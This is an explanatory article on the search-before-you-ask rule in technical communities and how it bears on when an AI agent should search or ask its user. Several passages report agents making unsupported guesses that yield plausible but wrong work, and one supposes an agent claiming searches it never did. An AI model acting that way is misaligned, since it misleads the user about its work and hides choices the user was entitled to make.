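# Search before you ask: technical communities' rules on questions, and when an AI agent should ask its user

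## The rule and who pays for a question

Under the search-before-you-ask rule, people should look for an existing answer before taking another person's time. Technical communities on the internet have held newcomers to this rule since the early 1980s. It matters again because of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user. An agent can search files, documentation and past conversations, or it can stop and ask the user. Its designers have to decide how much it should search before asking, and which questions only the user can answer.

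A programmer who has just joined a software project, for example, might change a few lines of code and need to run the project's tests before handing in the change. The tests are small programs that check whether the code still works, and she doesn't know the command that starts them. She could ask a colleague, but under the rule she first opens the README, the introductory file that most projects keep in their main folder. She finds the command there in half a minute, without interrupting her colleague. If neither the README nor any other document contains the command, she can fairly ask.

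Suppose an agent does the same job. A developer tells it to fix a bug, and after editing the code it needs the test command. The command is a discoverable fact because the agent can establish it by reading what it already has access to, so asking the developer would be a needless question. But suppose the project has two sets of tests, a quick one and a complete one that runs for an hour on rented servers, and no document specifies which to use for a small fix. The agent can find both commands in the files. Whether this fix is worth an hour on rented servers is a user-only question, because it depends on the developer's budget and how soon they need the fix, which no file records.

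### Where the rule came from

The rule took shape on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups older than the web, where new users kept posting the same questions. Mark Horton answered eighteen of them, including what "unix" stands for, in a message he posted repeatedly. In 1983 Eugene Miya, who represented NASA on a mailing list about space, began monthly posts of his own. According to Hersch's *FAQs about FAQs* (1998), Miya was as tired of the answers as of the questions, because people replied carelessly and contradicted one another, while the askers had looked neither in books nor at earlier replies. A list of frequently asked questions, or FAQ, replaced many hasty answers with one considered answer and reached people who had no access to the archives. It also reduced the number of repeated questions, which Hersch thought made the discussion groups hard to read. Later in 1983, according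 to Living Internet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) History*, Jerry Schwarz announced a list of "questions not to ask" and then published a FAQ under the milder title "Frequently Submitted Items".

The reply "RTFM", for "read the fucking manual" (or, politely, "fine manual"), dealt with a different nuisance, questions already answered in a manual the asker had. *LINPACK* (Dongarra, Bunch and colleagues, 1979), a users' guide to a library of mathematical programs, printed the initials at the table of contents and credited them to "Anonymous". The earliest Usenet example in *Etymology of RTFM* is a later message, from 1983, about a tape format. Its writer insulted people who do not read manuals, but also gave the manual number and appendix letter. The *RTFM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, also includes a polite sense, in which askers report that they have read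 the manual and are still stuck.

By 1995 many new users had no technical background. Hambridge (1995) wrote *Netiquette Guidelines* for them. The document, also known as RFC 1855, appeared in the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice, but it did not set a standard. Hambridge asked people to consider manuals, newspapers and help files before posting a question, and warned that they would otherwise get grumpy RTFM replies. She also advised them to read a group for one or two months before posting.

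The guidelines also made moderators responsible for posting the FAQ at regular intervals so that newcomers could find it. Newcomers did not have to search indefinitely. In Hersch's version, a newcomer looks for the FAQ, asks where it is if they can't find it, reads it, and posts the question if the FAQ doesn't answer it. The newcomer then posts a summary of the replies for everyone else.

### Four costs

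Getting an answer can burden people in four ways. Someone has to search, and someone has to read the question and answer it. Work may stop while the asker waits. If the answer is wrong, whoever acts on it bears the damage.

On a volunteer forum, the asker is expected to search first, which can take a lot of time. Hersch once spent a long time looking for information on the Intel 8051, a small processor, with every search tool he knew, and found only other people asking the same thing. Answering a question takes strangers' time. Hambridge wrote that most people on the internet have no time for general questions about the internet, and Raymond and Moen, in *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, remind askers that the people who reply are largely volunteers. Repeated questions also take a little time from everyone else who reads the group, since each one is another message to sift through.

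The asker has to wait for a reply, and the person who could give it may be asleep on another continent. The asker also bears most of the harm from a wrong answer. Hersch imagined a reader who built a project on a FAQ's claim that the Pentium processor had no bugs, then met a bug with terrible consequences. Searching first doesn't protect this reader, because the wrong answer is in the FAQ, where the rule sends people to look. Hambridge likewise warned readers not to assume that README files are accurate or up to date.

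Forums needed a rule because the asker decides whether to search or post, but other people do the work of answering. An asker who thinks only of her own convenience will post too early. The rule shifts the work back to her, since she is the one who benefits from it.

When an agent works for a user, nearly all four costs land on that user:

| Cost | On a volunteer forum | When an agent works for a user |
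|---|---|---|
| Searching | The asker | The user, in running time and usage fees |
| Answering | Volunteers, and everyone who reads the group | The user, who has to stop and reply |
| Waiting | The asker | The user, whose task stands still |
| Acting on a wrong answer | Mostly the asker | The user, and anyone who relies on the work |

In the right-hand column, there are no strangers to protect, so the argument from fairness mostly no longer applies. An agent should keep searching as long as the search is likely to burden the user less than the interruption it would avoid. For the test command, this means searching first, as on Usenet, and the case for doing so is even stronger because an agent can read a README in seconds. For the two sets of tests, the agent should ask. It could follow the old rule and search the project for an hour, but the developer would then pay for an hour of searching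 to avoid a question that takes ten seconds to answer. Methods for deciding when to stop searching and ask quantify this comparison.

An agent's question is also a different kind of interruption from a newsgroup post. It goes to one person, and the work may depend on the reply, whereas a post can be left until somebody with time and interest picks it up. A closer comparison is "talk", a program with which two people typed to each other live. In her guidelines, Hambridge called it an interruption to the other person, for use only when appropriate.

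### Guessing and carrying on

Besides searching and asking, an agent can guess and carry on. The Usenet guidelines barely covered guessing, since a person who posts a question has already decided against it. An agent that lacks the test command can try the one most projects in the same programming language use. Often that does no harm, because a wrong command tends to fail at once with an error message, so the attempt works as a kind of search. But if the agent wrongly assumes that the developer does not want the hour-long tests, no error message will reveal the mistake.

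*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a set of programming and database tasks with information missing, describes this as the usual failure of coding agents. The agents have ways to ask but seldom use them at the right moment. Instead, they make a confident assumption and deliver something plausible but wrong. Guessing seems to have no downside at the time, because it avoids the search, the answer and the wait. The risk is that the guess is wrong, and the user may never learn that there was a choice to make.

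A value that an agent fills in without evidence from a source or the user is an unsupported guess, even if it turns out to be right. This matters to Trinh and colleagues because most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks a careful question.

A good standard for agents has to discourage both guessing and needless questions. RTFM and the FAQ only discouraged asking, which left a person little choice but to go and read. An agent under the same pressure may read more, or it may guess more. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, therefore treats two faults as equally real: making silent assumptions about what the user wants, and asking for details that the user's own records already contain.

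### What an agent works with

An agent's language model receives the task and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is done. The actions available to the agent are called its tools. A coding agent typically has tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, while a phone agent has tools for tapping, typing and swiping.

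Asking the user is one more tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it is called AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's documentation allows one to four questions per call, each with two to four ready-made options, and recommends that applications add a free-text field. The agent pauses until the user replies, indefinitely if necessary. If the user may be away for long, the developer can have the program shut down and resume later from the saved session. The documentation distinguishes these clarifying questions from requests for permission, such as permission to delete a file. An agent may need permission even when it knows exactly what it proposes to do.

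Much of what an agent needs to know is in project instruction files, which people write for agents to read. The most common format is AGENTS.md, described on its website as a README for agents and used, according to the site, by more than 60,000 open-source projects. The site's sample file answers the question in the running example with the line "Run tests: `pnpm test`". A large project may have many such files. The one nearest to the code the agent is fixing takes precedence over the others, and whatever the user types in the conversation overrides them all. These files do for agents what Miya's monthly posts did for newcomers to the space list, and they become outdated in the same way. If a developer changes the test command without updating the file, an agent that searches carefully will still find the wrong answer.

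Some agents can also consult a stored history of what the user has said or done. Ning and colleagues supply a timeline of a fictional person's reservations, payments, messages and workouts. With a history, an agent can sometimes find an answer that only the user seemed able to give. If the developer chose the quick tests for every small fix over the past month, the agent has evidence for choosing them again, though not proof, since this fix may be an exception.

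To measure how well agents ask questions, researchers need thousands of consistent answers. They get them from a simulated user, a language model that is given the facts hidden from the agent and replies to its questions. Ning and colleagues instruct theirs to answer only what the agent asks. Trinh and colleagues restrict theirs further, so that it returns a stored answer when the question is about one of the gaps they prepared and "irrelevant question" otherwise. A simulated user is always available and doesn't get annoyed, so these experiments leave out the effort of answering and the time spent waiting unless the researchers account for them by counting questions.

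### Recall and precision

They use question recall, the share of needed questions that the agent asked, and question precision, the share of the agent's questions that were needed.

Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a program, and only the developer can decide four things: the version number, the release date, whether to drop support for an old system, and which customers get early access. The agent asks five questions. Three are about the date, the old system and the customers. In the other two, it asks for the test command, which is in the AGENTS.md file, and asks about the date again in different words. Its recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, because it guessed the version number without any support instead of asking.

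The agent's precision depends on whether the repeated question counts. Ning and colleagues give credit only for a request that covers a new point, so the repeat is waste and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Trinh and colleagues' formula counts any question aimed at a real gap as relevant, even if an earlier question already closed that gap, so the same agent scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision figures from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

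Neither figure means much alone. An agent that asked forty questions and covered all four points would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, while one that asked a single good question would have perfect precision but only 25% recall. Both figures also weight every question equally. The developer can fix a wrong version number with a small correction, whereas a wrong guess about the old system could leave paying customers with a program that no longer runs, yet recall counts each as one missed question out of four.

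## Raymond and Moen's guide to asking questions

*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, by Eric Raymond and Rick Moen, sets out the search-before-you-ask rule in about ten thousand words. It grew out of a question Raymond posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in August 2001, when his computer kept locking up. He described the symptoms, listed the tests he had already run, and got the information he needed. When he thanked the list, one member replied that he had got help because of how he had asked, not because of who he was, and suggested that he write up the episode for others. By 10 September, Webster's *Eric S. Raymond* (2001) had reprinted the guide's opening on the news site Linux Today. The guide was last revised in May 2014, and many software projects link to it from their help pages.

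One success by a man the mailing list already knew is weak evidence that a question's form matters more than the asker's reputation, and Raymond and Moen offer no measurements. Their guide is still useful because they explain why they want people to search first, so readers can check which of their reasons apply when an agent is asking.

### Seven places to look

Before posting a technical question, the asker should try to find the answer in these places, in this order:

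1. the archives of the forum or mailing list where the question would go
2. the web
3. the manual
4. the FAQ
5. inspection or experiment
6. a skilled friend
7. the source code, if the asker is a programmer

Most of these steps have a counterpart for a coding agent. It can read old bug reports instead of forum archives and AGENTS.md instead of a FAQ, and it can run a command to see what happens. The order suits people, who leave source code until last because they find it slow to read. A coding agent often has the code open already, so its best order depends on how much effort each source takes to consult. The skilled friend is harder to replace, since an agent often has nobody to ask except its user.

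The list also assumes that searching works. Mawhorter (2025), in *Just Ask Your Questions*, argues that advertising and machine-written pages have ruined web search, and that people should go back to asking someone they trust. His complaint is about the open web, so it doesn't apply to the project's README, which contains the test command.

Raymond and Moen set no upper limit on the search. They warn askers not to expect to solve a complicated problem with a few seconds of searching, and tell them to read the FAQs and think about the problem before approaching an expert.

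### What the question should contain

An asker who has searched should say so in the question and, better still, say what she learned. Reporting even a failed search is useful, because it records which search terms don't help. The GNU Hurd project, which develops an operating system, gives newcomers a model sentence with nonsense words. The asker is having trouble "frobbing the foo", has searched the web, and has found only instructions for frobbing a bar, which seem unrelated. This is more useful than "I searched and found nothing", because a reader can point out at once if frobbing a bar is the same job.

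Raymond and Moen also tell askers to describe their goal before the step they are stuck on. In their example, someone asks how to make the color picker in the drawing program FooDraw accept a hexadecimal value, a code that stands for a color. In the better version, the asker explains that she wants to replace the colors in an image with her own, that the only way she can see to do it is to edit them one by one, and that the color picker won't take the codes. Someone can then suggest a tool that replaces all the colors at once. The advice matters at least as much for an agent, because by the time it gets stuck it may be twenty steps away from the original request, and the user may not have followed any of them.

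When something is broken, Raymond and Moen want the raw symptoms rather than the asker's theory about the cause, unless the theory is clearly labeled as a guess. The programmer Julia Evans writes in *How to ask good questions* that she likes to state what she understands so far and then ask, "is that right?" Someone once told her that a chain of servers handles a certain kind of internet lookup. There is no such chain, and the mistake was easy to correct because it had been stated openly. The two pieces of advice suit different problems. A wrong theory can mislead someone diagnosing a fault, but in a question about how something works, the theory is what needs correcting. An agent can follow both by quoting the error message exactly and then stating its assumptions separately.

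An asker should search again before sending a follow-up question, because each answer brings new terms to look up. Suppose a helper replies that the asker probably has "a stuck zentry" (an invented word) and needs to clear it. "What's a zentry?" is a bad follow-up. In a good one, the asker says she has checked the manual and found zentries mentioned only under the -z and -p options, with nothing about clearing them. She then asks whether the helper means one of these or whether she is missing something.

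### Which reasons hold for an agent

Raymond and Moen give four reasons for this work: volunteers have little time, effort shows that the asker is serious, people learn by searching, and public questions build up an archive.

Raymond and Moen describe expertise as plentiful and the time to share it as scarce, so it is smarter to ask for a pointer to a good explanation than for the explanation itself, and to say exactly what kind of help would do. This applies almost unchanged to agents, since a developer who has to stop work to reply is also short of time. Their view that nobody is entitled to an answer, which they hold because askers don't pay, doesn't carry over. An agent's user is paying, and a user who ignores a necessary question damages their own task.

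The argument from effort is weaker when applied to an AI agent. Raymond and Moen want proof that the asker isn't "a lazy sponge", and a person can provide it by reporting an evening's reading, because a lazy person wouldn't have done it. An agent can read forty files in the time it takes a person to find one, so a long list of files is little evidence of how carefully it considered the question.

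Two studies of job applications on Freelancer.com show what happens to such signals when they take little effort to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that before language models, applicants who put in more effort wrote proposals that sent a stronger signal. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, more effort was associated with a weaker signal. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced, and that employers looked at work histories instead.

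Open-source projects report the same trouble. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes friction as a "natural, if imperfect filter" that used to protect maintainers, but contributing now takes much less effort. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* quotes a maintainer who asks how much time he owes to something the sender spent no time on.

All of these people are deciding which strangers deserve attention, but a developer who has given an agent a job has already made that decision. The developer needs to know whether the question is necessary, so the content of the search matters more than its length. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model drop a question as already answered only if it can cite the passage that answers it. When they removed this check from one coding agent, question precision fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

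Raymond and Moen explain that people who send curt replies such as RTFM believe the information is easy to find and that the asker will learn more by finding it than by being spoon-fed. In Intercom's *Supercharge your learning with the 15-minute rule*, an engineer agrees, writing that he would never have learned to solve problems himself if he had passed on every bug without trying to understand it. A person who finds the test command in the README remembers where to look next time. But reading a file doesn't change an agent's language model, so the agent will have to search again in its next session unless it stores what it found.

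To decide what to store, an agent can use the two conditions Evans gives in *How to answer questions in a helpful way* for when documentation is especially worth writing: people keep asking the question, and the answer rarely changes. The question of which test command to run meets both. The agent may also need to ask repeatedly whether the developer will pay for an hour on rented servers, but that answer could be different next week.

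The reason to ask in public is that the thread is archived. Search engines index most mailing lists, so the next person with the same problem can find the answer, and developers can see which questions recur and improve the manual. Raymond and Moen therefore ask people to post a short note once they have solved the problem, with "FIXED" in the subject line. An agent usually asks in a private session, so if two developers work on the same project, one may answer a question on Monday and the other may get the same question from her own agent on Tuesday. Other agents can find the answer only if somebody copies it to a place where they will look, such as AGENTS.md. The agent that asked can propose the addition itself as soon as it has the answer.

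A report of the search also shows the person answering what to leave out, whoever did the searching. Evans (2021) writes in *How to get useful answers to your questions* that when she asks something vague, people often start by explaining things she already knows. A developer whose agent asks "How do I run the tests?" will likewise point to the README, which the agent may have already read. The agent can prevent this by reporting where it looked, what it found, and why that didn't answer the question.

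Some experimental evidence supports asking in this concrete way. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and had two language models write questions about the gaps. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. The answerable questions tended to request something the user could provide, such as an error log, or a precise value, such as a version number. They also tended to be narrower and to concern things the user could do or see. By these criteria, "Which Python version?" is a good question and "What is the optimal version?" is a bad one.

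Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant, answerable and not repetitive. A coding agent solved 36.8% of the tasks using this model's questions, with an average of 3.0 questions. It solved 35.6% using GPT-5's questions, with an average of 5.1, and 22.4% with no questions. When they left answerability out of the training, the success rate dropped to 24.4%. A simulated user answered the questions from the full bug report, so the results don't reflect the trouble a real person would have had answering them. The experiment also didn't test whether it helps for the agent to tell the user what it has already searched.

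### Objections to the guide

Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, a question site with its own search rules, measured the guide at 32 pages and 10,289 words. In *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You*, on his blog Coding Horror, he doubts that it can reach its audience, because he thinks people who ask careless questions have no idea where to find such a document and wouldn't have the patience to read it. He also thinks that berating users doesn't improve them, and that developers should write software that guides people and tolerates their mistakes.

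The first half of this objection mostly doesn't apply to agents. A developer can load instructions into an agent before it starts, so it doesn't have to look for them. The instructions can also be short. *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, is about a page long and tells coding agents not to ask for anything they can learn from "a quick, low-risk discovery read". An agent may still not follow its instructions.

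The complaint about tone is stronger. Raymond and Moen call people who won't do their homework "losers", and Evans finds the guide hostile. She also thinks it is extremely unreasonable of them to expect askers to exhaust every other option first. She asks colleagues things she could have looked up, and doesn't consider that a disaster. The same attitude in an agent's instructions could easily lead to more unsupported guesses.

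*How To Answer Questions The Smart Way*, a reply to the guide, objects that the guide has roughly ten thousand words on how to ask and fewer than four hundred on how to answer. The reply argues that people who need help are busy too. They may have a deadline, or may have inherited a problem they know nothing about and want only to get back to their real work. The reply also urges communities to accept that the original reasons for a custom may no longer hold.

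Those few hundred words are the part of the guide that Evans likes. Raymond and Moen tell helpers to be gentle, to admit when they aren't sure, and to link to the documentation instead of just replying "RTFM". A helper shouldn't suggest what the asker has already tried. Afterward, the helper should work out what change to the manual would save anyone from having to answer the question again, and send that change to the manual's maintainers. Evans adds that the link should lead to the right passage, since the manual for one common Unix program is 44,000 words long.

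Raymond and Moen also advise helpers to ask "probing questions" that bring out more detail and turn a bad question into a good one. When a developer gives an agent a task, the agent is the helper. If it asks whether a small fix justifies an hour on rented servers, it is following this advice, which doesn't require the seven-step search first. If it asks for the test command, it is like the newcomer who hasn't opened the manual. The seven steps are a good model for discoverable facts, and the advice to helpers is a better one for user-only questions, although the agent still has to look far enough to know which kind of question it has.

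### Putting a limit on the search

Engineers inside companies have added a limit on searching, which the guide lacks. Matt Ringel, a network architect at the internet company Akamai, described the best-known version in a blog post. *You must try, and then you must ask* (Sauers, 2013) reproduced the post's opening. Someone who is stuck spends fifteen minutes on the problem in whatever way they like, and if they still have no answer, they must ask. According to College Info Geek, a site for students, they must also document every aspect of the problem during those fifteen minutes.

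The length varies, and none of these accounts includes a measurement to justify it. A writer in TechWell's *What Do You Do When You're Stuck on a Problem?* (2015) had kept to twenty minutes for about twenty years. Feldroy, in *The Thirty Minute Rule*, allows thirty. *The Ten Minute Thinking Rule* (2011) sets only a minimum. Anyone who wants to interrupt a colleague must first spend ten minutes alone on the problem and be able to show the attempt.

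A minimum search time protects the colleague, while a maximum protects the asker and the employer who pays them both. A company is a closer model for agents than a volunteer forum because one party pays for both the search and the answer. Evans asks a question if it takes a colleague five minutes and saves her two hours. The Intercom engineer likewise sees no merit in spending three hours on something a teammate could have solved in ten minutes.

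Fifteen minutes is the wrong limit for an agent, which can read a small project's entire documentation in that time and run up a bill doing it. A limit on money spent or places searched would make more sense. The agent should still ask when it reaches the limit, and it should still take notes, because they become the report that goes with the question. Feldroy also points out that people are often stuck because they lack a piece of knowledge that skill can't replace. An agent facing a user-only question is in that position, and once it recognizes this, it has no reason to keep searching until it reaches the limit.

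### Rewriting an agent's question

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug in the way a shop's software rounds prices. It decides to run the complete tests, discovers that it can't get into the rented servers, and asks the developer:

> How do I log in to the test servers?

The developer might simply send a password, and then pay for an hour of testing that they never wanted. The agent has asked about a step and left out the goal, just like the person struggling with FooDraw's color picker. It also hasn't mentioned anything it read or tried. By Raymond and Moen's standards, it should have written something like this:

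> I've fixed the rounding bug and want to check the fix before handing it in. The quick tests pass. AGENTS.md also lists the complete tests, which take an hour on the rented servers, but I found nothing about when to run them in that file, the README or the last twenty bug fixes. Which would you like?
>
> a) Hand in the fix now (my suggestion, because it changes only one function).
>
> b) Run the complete tests first. You would have to start them, because I have no login for the servers.

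The goal now comes first, and the login appears only under the option that needs it. The agent reports its search in one sentence and leaves out the other files it opened, which fits Raymond and Moen's warning that volume is not precision. They also find groveling distracting, so the agent doesn't apologize for asking. The lettered options and the marked suggestion follow Trail of Bits, and let the developer answer with a single letter. The suggestion is the agent's judgment, but the developer can see the reason for it and overrule it. The agent's report of its search has to be true for this to work. If the agent never looked at the last twenty bug fixes, the developer will wrongly conclude that there is no established practice.

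The developer might reply, "Just run the smoke tests." The agent doesn't recognize that name, so it follows the zentry rule and searches the project for "smoke". If it finds one script with that name, it runs it. If it finds two, one for the website and one for the payment system, it names both and asks which one the developer means. Afterward it can offer to add a line to AGENTS.md about small fixes, but it should first check whether the developer meant the answer as a general policy or only for this fix.

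## Stack Overflow: duplicate questions and a search-first service for agents

Raymond and Moen could only ask people to search before posting. Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, built that request into its software. When someone writes a new question, the site lists older ones with matching titles. If the person posts a duplicate anyway, other members can close it and link to the earlier answers. Researchers can download the site's posts and votes, which has let them study why people post duplicates and whether duplicates do any harm.

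Members close questions because they want to build an archive. Jon Skeet has long had the site's highest reputation, a score earned mainly from other members' votes for one's posts. In *Stack Overflow Culture* (2018), he describes the goal as a repository of high-quality questions and answers, but he isn't sure that askers know about it. Joel Spolsky, who founded the site with Atwood, describes the asker's side in Joel on Software's *Strange and maddening rules* (2018). Someone with an urgent problem has heard that Stack Overflow can help, and has no time for "some nerd's complicated protocol".

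### Closing a duplicate

Members explain the procedure in a FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for the family of question sites that includes Stack Overflow.

1. A member notices that a new question repeats an older one. Experienced members can vote to close it, and others can flag it. Either way, the member pastes in a link to the older question, and the site posts a comment about it under the new one.
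2. The question closes when enough voters agree. A moderator can close it alone, and so can a member with a gold badge in one of the question's subjects. The asker can also accept the suggestion, which closes the question at once.
3. A banner with a link to the older question appears at the top. The closed question stays on the site, but new answers have to go on the older one. If the closed question has no answers and only one link, the site sends visitors without an account straight to the older question.
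4. An asker who disagrees can edit the question to explain how it differs and submit it for review. Members who can vote to close can also vote to reopen.

According to *Mining Duplicate Questions in Stack Overflow* (Ahasanuzzaman, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2016), users need a reputation of 15 to flag a question and more than 3,000 to close one.

Two questions are duplicates if the same answers would serve both, however differently they are worded. Questions that differ only in a few numbers or variable names count as duplicates, but not those that need a detailed explanation to show how they are related. The asker may still have to do some work to apply the older answers. In Stack Exchange's *Overuse of possible duplicate claim to evade or disqualify answers*, a member compares the older question to teaching material and the closed one to a tutorial exercise that the student can solve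 with it.

Members normally can't close a question as a duplicate of one that has no accepted or upvoted answer, because the point is to lead people to better answers. People who wrote "RTFM" faced no similar requirement to check that the manual contained the answer. There is no automatic penalty for asking a duplicate, but someone who asks several may attract downvotes and eventually lose the ability to ask. The FAQ advises askers to compare the words they searched for with the title of the older question.

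Most closed duplicates stay on the site because their wording helps other people search. Atwood argued in Stack Overflow's *Dr. Strangedupe* (2010) that people describe the same problem in completely different words, so each variant gives the next person another chance of finding the answer. He wanted four or five variants, not dozens, and said it was a myth that one perfect question could cover every case. He also wanted variants to have their own answers so that readers wouldn't have to click through to another page. Closed duplicates can keep the answers they already have, but they can't receive new ones.

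A project can do the same for its agents. If developers call the quick tests "smoke tests", a line in AGENTS.md that lists both names will help an agent find the right command when a developer uses that term.

### Why people ask again

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues collected 130,888 questions that members had closed as duplicates between August 2008 and September 2014. They sampled 600 of them, 100 from each year from 2009 to 2014. Two of the researchers compared each with the older question and chose one main reason for the repeat:

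| Why the person asked again | Share |
|---|---|
| Hadn't searched the site first | 35.5% |
| Didn't know what was causing the problem | 19.0% |
| The older question's title didn't match | 17.0% |
| The older question was too brief to understand | 12.0% |
| The older question concerned a different kind of program | 7.0% |
| Didn't know the technical term | 5.5% |
| The older question was too long and hard to follow | 4.0% |

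The search-before-you-ask rule is meant to prevent the behavior in the first row, which accounts for about a third of the sample. Another 48.5% of the duplicates happened because the asker described the problem differently from the older question. One person wanted to save objects from a Java program to a file and read them back later, and the site already had the answer under "serialization", the programming term for this. Someone else wanted a timer for an animation and overlooked a question about a timer for a database connection. In the remaining 16%, the older question was too badly written to help.

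These shares are estimates, because Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues worked from the posts and comments and couldn't see what anyone had typed into a search box. In one example, they inferred that the asker probably hadn't searched, since an older question had a similar title. But someone who had searched with the wrong words might have posted the same question.

They also tested the site's own search on questions about six programming topics. The older question appeared among the first ten results for only 22 to 27% of the duplicates. This suggests that many of these askers would have missed the older question even if they had searched. It doesn't measure how often the search normally succeeds, since people who find an answer don't usually post a duplicate.

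The researchers' own program did better when it compared more of the text. For questions about the language Ruby, it put the older question among the first twenty results 33.4% of the time when it compared only titles. With the full text, subject tags and code, this rose to 66.1%. Adding a general dictionary of related words made almost no difference, probably because programmers use specialized vocabulary. This is a reason for an agent to search with the exact error message and the code around it as well as a short summary of the problem.

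Gao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *I Know What You Are Searching For*, found that about 80% of the terms differ between a duplicate and its original. In one example, someone asked about the difference between "-a//b" and "a//b" in Python. The older question was titled "Floor division with negative number", and the two titles shared only the word "division". When the researchers searched Google for the newer title, the older question wasn't in the first 50 results.

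Gao and colleagues trained a language model on past duplicates to rewrite a question in several ways, then searched with all the versions. They report that for badly worded queries, this finds the original question more often than Google does. They could train the model only because Stack Overflow had kept its duplicates, each of which gives a second description of the same problem.

For an agent, then, one failed search is weak evidence that no answer exists. Suppose it searches a project for "run tests" and finds nothing, because the README lists the command under "Verifying your build". It should try "verify", "check" and "build" before it asks the developer, which takes only seconds. A language model's training covers general programming terms such as serialization and floor division, so it is more likely to miss names that exist only inside one project. If the agent still has to ask,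 it should tell the developer which words it tried.

### What the repeats add

Lima, Steinmacher and colleagues (2022) say in *Looking for related discussions on GitHub Discussions* that duplicates cause much the same problems as on Usenet: they add clutter, take up experts' time and make people wait needlessly. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found that almost 65% of duplicates took more than a day to close, so the wait can be long.

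But a person who posts without searching may still get help quickly. According to earlier research summarized in *Towards Exploring the Code Reuse from Stack Overflow during Software Development* (2022), more than 92% of questions on expert topics receive an answer, in a median time of 11 minutes. Someone who expects to search for longer than that saves time by posting but takes up volunteers' time, as on Usenet.

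Abric, Clark and colleagues (2019) found in *Can Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow Benefit the Software Development Community?* that about 53% of closed questions are closed as duplicates, and that roughly 9% of duplicates get more views than the original. In those cases, more people may be searching with the duplicate's wording.

The researchers then scored how similar each duplicate's text was to its original, from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (identical text). Duplicate questions averaged 0.204 and their answers about 0.23, while random pairs scored around 0.01. Even when two questions had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, the median similarity of their answers was only 0.363. Abric and colleagues concluded that duplicates often attract different answers, and recommended that the site reconsider its policy of closing them.

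The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The scale measures shared words, so the same advice in different words gets a low score. A low score could mean a new solution or a new explanation of the old one. A new explanation can still help a reader who didn't follow the first, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

Abric and colleagues also reconstructed each asker's reputation at the moment of posting and found almost no difference between those who asked duplicates and those who asked new questions. The two groups differed more in how many questions they had asked before, with the typical asker of a duplicate having posted 22 fewer. People can earn reputation by answering, so a knowledgeable member may still have little experience asking questions.

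Most repeated questions are asked again only once, according to research summarized in *Negative Results of Image Processing for Identifying Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow* (2024). About 15% are asked again more than twice, and one was asked again 558 times.

### What gets a question answered

Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2018), in *How to ask for technical help?*, used 87,373 questions from one month in 2014 to test a claim close to the kernel developer's remark to Raymond that wording counts for more than reputation. They counted a question as successful if the asker accepted an answer, and 35% were successful. They excluded edited or closed questions, so the results don't cover duplicates.

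Calefato and colleagues found that questions with a code sample had about twice the odds of success, after controlling for the other factors. Questions of 200 words or more had 35% lower odds than those under 90 words, and questions that expressed negative emotion had 19% lower odds. Links made no measurable difference overall. The researchers included links partly because askers use them to show that they have already searched. People also add links for other reasons, so this result is only weak evidence that showing you have searched doesn't help.

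The most trusted members also had more than three times the odds of success that new members had. Part of this gap arises because success is measured by accepted answers, and newcomers often don't know that they should accept one. When the researchers read 100 unsuccessful questions from new users, they found that 17 had received an answer that solved the problem, and another 21 had received one that might have helped.

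They illustrated the effects with a long, exasperated question from a new user about totals in a report. Their model gave it a 9% chance of success. A neutral tone, a shorter text and some code raised the estimate to 28%. For a trusted member, the same changes raised it from 23% to 55%. These are correlations, and people who include code may also have clearer problems. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the kernel developer was right about reputation.

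The findings suggest that an agent, too, should keep its question short and quote the failing line of code.

### Wrong closures, old answers and lost newcomers

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues point out that members sometimes close a question as a duplicate when it isn't one. The asker then has to explain how the two questions differ before anyone can post a new answer. This is hardest for beginners, who may not understand either question well enough to explain the difference.

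An agent can make the same mistake without anyone noticing. For example, it might find an old message in which the developer chose the quick tests and apply that answer to a change in the payment system, where the developer would have wanted the complete tests. The agent can use the site's test for duplicates, under which an old answer settles a new question only if it would still be right in the new situation.

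The linked answer may also be out of date. *Towards Exploring the Code Reuse from Stack Overflow during Software Development* repeats a warning from earlier research that programmers can pick up security flaws by copying code from old posts. Closing duplicates adds to this risk by sending everyone to the same page, but it also gives members one place to post a correction if somebody notices the problem. Agents face a similar risk when the documents in their workspace conflict.

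Newcomers are much more likely than experienced members to have a question closed as a duplicate. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found that, among people who had posted duplicates, those with a reputation below 100 had asked about six questions for every duplicate, while those above 10,000 had asked about 270. The FAQ reminds members that beginners are still learning the terminology and may not have known what to search for.

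Calefato and colleagues also surveyed 43 users, several of whom complained of rudeness. One wrote that students who "get flamed" are unlikely to return, and another preferred to read the site through Google without an account. The researchers had advertised the survey on social media, so it can't show how common such experiences are. They found no hostility toward other members in a sample of 240 questions. Earlier studies suggested that hostility appears mostly in comments, which don't affect the writer's reputation.

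In April 2018 the company published a blog post by Jay Hanlon, one of its executives, titled *Stack Overflow Isn't Very Welcoming. It's Time for That to Change.* The company introduced a code of conduct later that year, and in 2024 it opened the Staging Ground, where experienced members help newcomers improve a question before it becomes public. Members have defended the practice of closing questions. On Meta Stack Exchange, a request to abolish it, "especially for duplicates", has a score of minus 48.

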